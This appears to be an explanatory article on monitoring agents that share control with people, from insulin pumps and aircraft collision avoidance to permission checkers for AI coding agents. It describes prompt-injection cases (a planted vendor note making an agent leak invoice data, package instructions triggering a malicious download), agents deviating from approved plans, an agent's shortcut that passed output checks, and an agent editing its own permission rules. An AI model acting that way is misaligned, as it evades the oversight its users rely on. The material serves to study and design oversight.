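# AI monitoring agents that share control of a system with people

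## What a monitoring agent with shared control is

A monitoring agent is an automated system that watches people and machines work together and judges whether something is going wrong. Some monitoring agents only record or warn. Others share control, which means they can stop an action or take over, while people keep controls of their own. Engineers have fitted these agents to fighter aircraft and passenger cars. More recently, software companies have added them to coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Many of the difficulties predate AI, and researchers who studied autopilots and process plants in the 1970s and 1980s would recognise them.

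### A loop with several controllers

Any controller, human or machine, works in a loop. It observes the state of a system, chooses an action, acts, and uses the observed result to choose the next action. Automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes is an everyday example. A sensor measures glucose several times an hour, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading and sets the background dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. The next readings show whether the dose was about right, and the algorithm adjusts. If the readings are wrong, the algorithm still acts on them, as when someone sleeps on the sensor and causes a low reading that doesn't reflect their blood glucose.

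The dosing algorithm shares control of the insulin pump with people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through this case in detail. The wearer estimates the carbohydrate in a meal and starts the mealtime dose, can override the device's recommendations, and can switch the automation off. A parent or school nurse may do this for a child, and clinicians adjust the algorithm's settings. A *hybrid system* consists of people, AI systems and the organisation around them, jointly doing a task. A *co-controller* is a person or agent that can change what the system does while another controller can change it too, so the wearer and the dosing algorithm are co-controllers of the pump. The algorithm is the *task agent* because it does the work. A separate monitoring agent would watch the dosing, and perhaps the wearer as well, for signs of trouble.

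### Four roles

The most useful thing to know about a monitoring agent is what it can do once it has judged that something is wrong.

- A *recorder* keeps a log and changes nothing while the system runs. The pump's event log is one; a clinician may read it at a quarterly review.
- An *adviser* tells a person. The pump's predictive alarm wakes the wearer before glucose falls too low.
- A *gate* stands between a proposed action and its execution, and allows or blocks it. A gate on the pump might refuse a mealtime dose ten times the usual size.
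- A *take-over agent* issues commands of its own. On the pump it might set a new delivery rate, whatever the algorithm or the wearer had asked for.

Gates and take-over agents are co-controllers, but recorders and advisers are not, because a log or alarm changes nothing in the system until somebody reads or answers it.

In practice, an adviser can have as much control as a gate, because a person who accepts every piece of advice has given the decision away, even if the design formally leaves it with them. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that if an operator merely passes on a computer's instructions, the computer could just as well drive a more reliable device directly. The roles still differ when the person disagrees, since the person can simply ignore an adviser but needs some way to overrule a gate. A gate can fail by letting a bad action through or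 by holding up a good one, which is serious if the good one was urgent. A take-over agent can also do harm through actions that nobody proposed.

Both kinds are in use. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls of a fighter aircraft and pulls up when it calculates that the plane is about to hit the ground. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. A *permission checker* is a gate for software agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges the coding agent's actions before they run, in place of a human approver (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). OpenAI's equivalent for its own coding agent is Codex Auto-review, which it calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

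Auto GCAS and automatic braking check what happens while a human is in control, and the permission checker checks an AI. Neither kind of check is new. Bainbridge listed machine checks on human error, from simple hardware interlocks to complex computation during operation. Except where a fixed sequence matters, she recommended checking the effects of an operator's actions rather than the steps, because checking the steps assumes the designer knows which strategy the operator is using.

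### Where the agent sits

Engineers have long used the term *supervisory control* for a person overseeing a machine that runs its own control loop. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, defined it as an arrangement in which a computer closes the loop with a physical process, while one or more people program the computer intermittently and receive information from it continually. In one form, the process keeps running and the person occasionally changes how it works. In another, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits, which is roughly how people use coding agents. Roboticists liked supervisory control partly because it tolerates slow communication. The machine handles time-critical feedback locally, so delay only limits how often the person can assign tasks. A monitoring agent operates between the machine's fast loop and the supervisor's slow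 one.

Gaube and colleagues give a fuller description, with two layers. The *task layer* holds the task itself, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and structures around them. The *oversight layer* holds the oversight task, the people assigned to it, their organisation, and, optionally, technology that supports them. In their hospital example, the task layer includes an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans and the radiologists who decide what to do. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance, and software flags possible misdiagnoses. The overseers run a loop of their own around the whole task layer, in which they monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The layers describe roles, so one radiologist can use the tool and oversee it within the same minute.

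Gaube and colleagues also split the oversight layer into three functions. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Gates and take-over agents belong to real-time oversight. A recorder can serve all three functions, though its log is most useful to people who have days or weeks to study it.

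On this map, a monitoring agent occupies the optional slot for oversight technology. Gaube and colleagues' examples are warning systems, dashboards and audit logs, which fit their definition of oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that "may be technologically supported". The definition fits a gate much less well, because the technology itself intervenes. By this definition, an automatic block is not an act of human oversight. The human activity is choosing the rules, deciding which cases should reach a person, and reading the record afterwards. The distinction matters because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A company that offered its permission checker as proof of human oversight would need to show that people actually do those tasks.

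The agent also needs oversight, because its mistakes now change what happens in the task layer and attackers can target it. Gaube and colleagues partly allow for this. Their template for documenting an oversight arrangement has an entry for the failure modes of the oversight technology, and they note that attackers may exploit the oversight itself.

A permission checker also moves the user from approving each output, usually called being *in the loop*, to watching with the ability to intervene, called being *on the loop*. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the 2025 research seminar that produced the framework, includes an account by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz of what an effective overseer needs: enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. When a gate decides before anyone has looked, the overseer has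 neither the power nor the facts in that case, and has them only for the general policy.

### Oversight and control

Other writers use "oversight" more narrowly than this report does. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, compared how writers on management and on AI use "oversight" and "control" and found the usage muddled. They propose separating the two by time and purpose. Under their proposal, control consists of operational measures that prevent failures, applied before or during operation. Oversight either comes afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to prevent future ones. Oversight can prevent a failure only through control. For example, when an anomaly detector alerts an operator, the operator must still use a control to prevent the failure.

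The four roles divide fairly cleanly between oversight and control. A recorder supports oversight, while gates and take-over agents exercise control. An adviser is a means of oversight that depends on somebody else's control, so a designer who installs one should be able to say who will act on its warnings and how. Gaube and colleagues would call a real-time override "oversight", whereas Manheim and Homewood would call it control, or oversight that triggers control. They disagree only over labels, and under either scheme a designer needs to ask who can change the outcome in time.

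Manheim and Homewood concede that the boundary depends on what one counts as the system. Inspectors at the end of an automated production line can count as overseers of the line, or as part of a single system with a human in the loop. They leave that choice to management and ask for it to be documented, because it affects how people run the system.

Their account of what control requires fits the newest monitoring agents less well. They write that control depends on either clearly defined limits or immediate human judgment about what to allow. A fuel-injection controller has defined limits, but a permission checker that runs on a language model must interpret what the user meant as well as follow written rules, and no person makes that judgment at the time. The checker therefore fits neither category, and its reliability has to be measured because nobody can derive it from a specification.

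### Why people need the help

The oldest reason for using monitoring agents is that people are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments first published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like device and report the occasional double step of its pointer. They missed more of these steps after about the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, and that urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Later researchers have found a similar decline in rats and jumping spiders.

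The cause of the decline is disputed. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal (a loss of *sensitivity*), they may demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter *criterion*), or their attention may wander for a while. A meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in most of them. Critics replied that observers in many modern experiments raise almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but when false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall, which looks like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every case. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. They also leave its cause open, though they point to recent studies in which greater motivation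 and interest reduced the decline. Those studies are hard to square with Mackworth's result on urging, unless perhaps telling people to care has a different effect from giving them a reason to care.

Something similar happens to people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. In a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for these approvals, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary use. Fading vigilance cannot explain why testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands early on, before they had much time to tire. OpenAI cites lack of expertise, alongside reviewer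 fatigue, as a reason users approve commands whose consequences they don't fully understand.

Speed is a separate problem that rest breaks don't solve. Bainbridge argued that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She thought a person could work out what was happening in a failure that unfolds over several minutes and shut the process down. For failures that happen within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

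Manheim and Homewood make the same point about fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. Their other example is software. Even the developers of a complex system often don't understand what a change to its code will do, so watching an AI make such changes in real time achieves little. An automated reviewer would be fast enough to keep up, but it would not necessarily understand the changes any better.

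Bainbridge argues more broadly that automation tends to enlarge the human problems it was meant to remove. Designers see operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but operators are still left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails, which requires skills that fade without use, at a moment when something unusual has gone wrong. Another is checking that the automatic controller is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention because, as she observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

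Her remedy for the vigilance problem was an automatic alarm, which is in effect a monitoring agent. She overstated slightly when she called sustained watching for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", since breaks and feedback help, but her recommendation still holds. She also saw that somebody has to notice when the alarm system is not working, and that an operator will not watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. One of her suggestions was "alarms on alarms". A monitoring agent takes over the watching that people do worst, but people still have to watch the agent, which is a smaller and duller job of the same kind.

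Meanwhile, some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, responded to the prospect of autopilots turning pilots into monitors by asking whether computers should monitor the pilots instead. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, revives the idea and gives the spelling checker as a familiar example. It also argues that the person must keep ultimate control, largely because the person is held accountable, though it grants that this will not always produce the better outcome. A spelling checker only gives advice, so it is consistent with that principle. Auto GCAS is harder to reconcile with it, because a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot give permission to pull up.

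## Deciding whether an agent should share control

Auto GCAS is an easy case for shared control, because an unconscious pilot will otherwise hit the ground. More often the person is awake and might catch the problem, so the designer has to find out what the person and the agent each add to the other. That requires testing the person alone, the agent alone, and the two together in the planned arrangement, all on the same cases. Researchers often don't test the agent alone. If a hospital only compares its doctors with and without an AI tool, it learns whether the tool helps the doctors, but not whether the two together do better than the tool alone.

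Each arrangement makes two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets pass, and the *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. If a fraction *p* of all actions are harmful, a missed one costs *H* and a needless block costs *B*, then the expected cost per action is

*p* × miss rate × *H* + (1 − *p*) × false-block rate × *B*

plus whatever the checking itself costs. A designer rarely knows all of these numbers, but can usually say something about them by asking how fast the harm arrives, whether anyone can undo it, how rare it is, and whether the person sees anything the agent can't.

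### Four questions about the task

If harm would arrive before a person can decide what to do, the person can't share control, and the choice is between an agent that acts alone and no protection. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or denied requests from an office agent. The median decision took 16 seconds with a short prompt, and 33 to 39 seconds when the screen also showed the history behind the request.

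*H* depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm, and developers already reason this way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. A good backup can be more useful than any monitor because it also covers deletions that both the person and the agent would miss, though it doesn't help with a leaked password.

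When disasters are rare (*p* is tiny), even a low false-block rate produces many more needless blocks than prevented disasters, so sharing control is worthwhile only if the agent is very accurate or the harm is very large. People are also more likely to miss rare events, as they were when watching Mackworth's clock, while software doesn't lose attention through boredom.

A person and an agent can do better together than either could alone only if the person sees something the agent can't. Otherwise, adding the person mostly adds delay. Even when the person does know something extra, the arrangement has to let them use that knowledge, which a stream of yes-or-no prompts may not do.

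### One dangerous prompt each

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in August 2026, when it made its permission checker the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the checker's decisions on the same commands.

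The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the checker stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped 137 of the same commands. The checker also stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the checker allowed.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

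Anthropic did not test the person and the checker together, but the table shows the range of possible results. If either one could block a command, the pair would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Keeping the person would thus have added six catches, about one for every 175 sessions of reviewing prompts, even though every session in the study contained a dangerous command. If the checker could only warn, the result would have depended on how testers responded. They would have stopped 143 commands if they ignored every warning and 943 if they heeded every one. Whether the checker can block commands or only warn therefore matters far more here than whether a person works alongside a checker that can block.

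The checker's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so that fall compares different testers at different points in a session and doesn't track any one person over time. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show that prompt. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline comes from differences between the testers rather than from fatigue.

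The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing at stake and lacked knowledge that might make a developer stop at a command, such as which database holds the customers' data. The study therefore probably understates what an attentive owner would catch. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to catch, and people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if developers on their own projects stopped five times as many commands as the testers did, they would stop 68%, still well short of the checker.

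A more serious gap is that the experiment measured only misses. It scored only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the checker would stop harmless work that a person would let through. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in a thousand is harmful and that the checker needlessly blocks one percentage point more of the harmless commands than people do. With the study's miss rates, the checker is the better choice if letting one harmful command through does more damage than about 13 needless blocks. A deleted production database would easily meet that condition, but an overwritten scratch file might not.

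The software developer Simon Willison, writing on his weblog the day after the announcement, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the checker would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in documents. He described an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking download command that fetches a malicious program. He couldn't see how any version of the checker would stop this, and he concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that could do harm.

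### What people do in ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign of reflexive clicking. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine, and Anthropic grants that most of them probably are.

By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. In the survey by Salerno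 and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved by default. So without a permission checker, often nobody would be checking what the agent does, and a designer who measures "the person alone" should measure how that person will behave after a few months.

Inadequate review by users can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and inadequate review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

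For its third piece of evidence, Anthropic compared manual approval and auto mode sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

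These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was risky. The comparison comes from real work and agrees with the experiment, but it can't show that switching modes would have prevented the harm.

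### The case for equipping people better

Anthropic concludes that software should approve actions because people do it badly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh give a reason to doubt this conclusion. They argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails, and that intervention depends on the other three. Builders tend to provide a way to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The user then becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for failures they had little control over. By this argument, the 13.6% figure reflects the design of the prompt at least as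 much as people's ability to judge actions.

Researchers at a computational biology laboratory test coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly as a stand-in for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted tolerance and would have passed if the team had checked only the output. The lead researcher found the mistake by going through the agent's steps.

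Here the researcher did catch the shortcut, but only after the run, with time and a record to study, so the case supports expert auditing more than approval prompts. A monitoring agent could probably have caught it too if the instructions had included the rule about averaging each fly's data first, which the researcher knew but nobody had thought to write down.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer malicious requests when an approval prompt gives them better information. In their running example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send that report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the problem is where the file came from. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them malicious,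 on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the malicious requests. This fell to 43% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also added the user's original instruction and a full log. It was 24% with a screen that organised the same facts around the consequence of the action, though the adjusted difference between the last two screens was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect.

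So Passi and Singh are right that the person's miss rate isn't constant. But with the better screens, decisions took about twice as long as with the conventional prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts a day would take 55 minutes. The better screens also need a monitor to track where each file came from, so a monitoring agent does most of the work of assessing a request before the person sees it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' own monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. Used as a gate, it cut the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43% to 5% for one agent.

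Better screens don't solve the attention problem either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, include self-control among their conditions for effective oversight, which partly means being able to keep one's attention on the task. If the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the person fails this condition no matter how much the screen shows. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

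Developers who can choose how to oversee an agent don't seem to spend much time watching it work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards, but rarely monitored the agent during the run. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the interviewers, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made watching less necessary. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works are not independent. Still, the stage these developers rarely monitored is the one where a permission checker operates. Anthropic and its critics agree about the approval prompt more than they appear to, but they disagree about whether to replace the person's part in it or rebuild it.

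### Fewer and larger decisions

Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests a possible compromise, since people may oversee well when the decisions are few and large enough to be worth reading.

The figure is decent evidence about where people pay attention, but it is weak evidence about safety. Rejecting a plan takes little effort and often just means "do it another way". The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described going back and forth with the agent over plans, asking why it wanted two classes or laid out the folders as it did. Nobody has graded the rejected plans for danger, so the 39% may consist largely of design preferences. Still, people who read a plan can notice a danger that they would miss if they approved it without reading.

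An agent's actions can also differ from its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful proxy for the agent's work, even though several of them also described agents that strayed from their instructions. In the auditor example, the user could have approved a good plan, because the trouble began only when the agent read the vendor's note. So when people approve plans, something else needs to check the agent's actions against them. Software suits this job because the checking is fast, repetitive and dull.

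Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested another kind of large decision, standing rules set in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action separately. Another wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rule-writers blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for the other group.

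Most of them had declined to make the large decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions to be made case by case, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that came up. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no useful one, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They reported feeling as much in control as everyone else did. Yan suggests that the four categories may have been too coarse for anyone to commit to. A plan for a particular task is more specific than a standing rule, so people may find it easier to commit to, but none of these studies tests that. The safest conclusion is that a larger decision helps only if it settles something. Salerno and colleagues sensibly suggest letting a user rule out a whole approach instead of only refusing the command on the screen.

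### What people and AI achieve together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

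People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research group used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

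In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Because the AI acted as an adviser, the findings apply only indirectly to gates. There were also losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27) and a possible gain in tasks where people created something (*g* = 0.19, not clearly different from zero). Approving a command is a choice among fixed options, while writing a plan is closer to creating something.

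*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern for generative AI. It repeated the 2024 analysis, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and by October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis could barely examine this, because only three of its experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. The finding about dividing tasks is exploratory, and the human checks on the automated pipeline were small.

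Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimism comes partly from how researchers run these experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had a condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants got both that feedback and an explanation from the AI, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better partner (*g* = 0.30, though the interval included zero). When they got an explanation but no feedback, the combinations did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). These are comparisons between studies, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. Still, the permission prompt is worryingly similar to the condition without feedback, because a person who approves a bad command may not find out for weeks, if ever.

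The experiment by Yan shows how the benefit of an accurate adviser can be lost when people make the final decision. In a third group, a model reviewed each of the 18 actions, let some run and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven overreach actions, along with three that the task required. If the model had blocked those actions itself, it would have stopped all of the overreach and 3 of the 11 useful actions. With the person deciding, 54% of the overreach was blocked and 97% of the useful actions went ahead. Some of the overreach that people approved was theirs to allow, because users generally know what they want better than the agent does. Most participants in every group, for example, let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and if they were happy with the call, it's hard to describe their approval as an error.

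A designer can look for this kind of knowledge in the cases that the agent gets wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) similarly sorts problems by whether the AI could solve them alone, to separate real collaboration from people adopting the AI's correct answers. In Anthropic's experiment, the equivalent cases are the 116 commands that the checker missed, of which testers stopped 6, or about 5%.

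### A decision procedure

1. Remove the hazard where possible. Take away access that the task doesn't need, and make actions reversible. If little harm remains, a recorder may be enough.
2. Compare the speed of the harm with the time a person needs to judge it, which for an informed approval is around half a minute. If the harm is faster, the agent has to act without asking. If no agent is reliable enough and the harm is unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice not to build the process still applies.
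3. Run the person, the agent and the intended combination on the same cases. Include plenty of acceptable actions, and keep the harmful ones rare enough that people behave as they would at work. Record who caught what, as in the table above.
4. If the agent misses much less than the person, and the person catches few of the agent's misses, make the agent a gate for routine actions and stop asking the person about each one. Give the person the plan, the limits and the record instead, and allow for the skills they will lose by no longer doing the routine work.
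5. If the person catches a worthwhile share of the agent's misses, find out which kinds of case they are and send only those to the person, with the evidence. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype like this, which approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For those, either the person or the agent should be able to block, because a person who can wave through the agent's objections may undo most of its benefit.
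6. Let the agent only advise when there is time for a person to decide and the person does better alone on these cases, as with the birds. The same goes for choices that turn on what the person wants, such as whether to buy travel insurance, and for work where a wrong block could do as much damage as a wrong approval. An agent that nobody has yet measured on the task should also start as an adviser, with its would-be blocks logged and compared with what happened.

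## Dividing authority between the person and the agent

If an agent will share control with a person, somebody has to decide what each may do and whose decision prevails when they disagree. Asking who is in charge doesn't settle this, because "in charge" can mean four different things.

*Ability* means having the means and skill to notice what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, so a skilled driver with half a second to react has very little ability. *Authority* is what a controller is allowed to do. *Control* means steering events towards a preferred result. It requires both ability and authority, but a driver who has both can still lack control while looking at a phone. People assign *responsibility* beforehand so that somebody has a duty to act, and assess it afterwards when they ask who is to blame.

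No controller, human or automated, should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. It is unfair to blame people for what they had no power to change, and unwise to give a controller authority it can't use well. Engineers developed these ideas for vehicles that people and automation steer together. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) call for ability, authority and responsibility to match in the same way in systems that include AI.

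The approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment broke this rule. Testers had full authority to stop a dangerous command but rarely did so. An employer who held such users responsible for whatever they approved would give them responsibility well beyond their ability. The employer could improve their ability with a better screen, or reduce both their authority and their responsibility.

Ability can also change within seconds, while designers usually fix authority in advance. They therefore need to separate *control authority*, which is what a controller may do to the system, from *change authority*, which is the right to alter how control is divided. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, gave the driver change authority over three levels of automation. The car could usually only propose a different level, but it could hand control back if the driver seemed drowsy or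 the automation was reaching its limits. It could also take more control to brake in an emergency or when the driver ignored repeated alarms. Even in an emergency, the driver could override it. The designers knew this left authority with the driver when the driver was least able to use it, but accepted the inconsistency because the law required an override.

### An allocation table

Suppose a company's developers use a coding agent on a live service, with a permission checker watching it. The checker can apply *soft protection*, which the developer can override with deliberate effort, or *hard protection*, which the developer can't override. An invented allocation might look like this:

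| What the coding agent tries to do | Who is able to judge it | The checker may | The developer may | Who may change this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit files under version control | Both | Log it | Stop or undo it | Developer |
| Delete files that have no backup | Developer, who knows if they matter | Block it (soft) | Override with a typed reason | Team lead |
| Delete records from the live database | Developer, if the screen lists the records | Hold it until the developer decides | Approve or refuse | Owner of the service |
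| Send a password outside the company | Checker | Block it (hard) | Ask for a new rule | Security team |
| Continue after ten blocked commands | Checker, which has the count | Pause the agent | Resume it | Team lead |

The table leaves out responsibility because the company should assign it last, once it knows what each person can do. Holding developers responsible for everything their agents do is reasonable for edits under version control. For the live database, it is reasonable only if the developer can see which records will be deleted. If the prompt shows only a script's name, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the prompt. If the hard block on passwords stops an urgent repair, the security team has to answer for the rule, because the developer had no authority to lift it. Software can't be held responsible, so its share always falls on the people who built, configured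 or deployed it.

The last column, change authority, is easy to neglect. Claude Code users who switch off permission checks, for example, exercise it over the whole table at once. The coding agent itself should not appear in that column. If the agent can edit the file that holds these rules, it has change authority in practice, even if the company didn't intend that.

### The dispute over the last word

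In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA, Billings (1991) made the classic case for leaving final authority with the person. He began with US regulations, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give that pilot nearly unlimited authority to match. He argued that to use this authority, the pilot has to be involved in the operation, informed about it, and able to monitor automation that behaves predictably. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, because people fail too. But when a pilot nears a safety limit, he wanted the automation to warn the pilot and leave time for a correction.

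He also argued from people's ability to handle unforeseen problems. Weather is only partly predictable, and aircraft sometimes break in ways that no designer foresaw, as when an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically in 1989. People can reason by analogy about a problem they have never met, which the computers of 1991 could do only in narrow fields. Some of those computers also had more authority than was justified by the information they had. Certain engine controllers cut an engine to idle if it ran too fast, whether or not the aircraft's other engines were working, which Billings called potentially "insubordinate".

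The dispute was sharpest over whether pilots should be able to exceed flight limits. The Airbus A320's computers keep the aircraft within set limits on bank and pitch, however hard the pilot pulls. The MD-11 had soft limits, which pilots could exceed by applying extra force. Boeing also chose soft limits, according to Aviation Today (1999). The article quoted Ron Rogers, an A320 captain from the pilots' union who wanted soft limits. He granted that pulling too hard can damage an aircraft, but said its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

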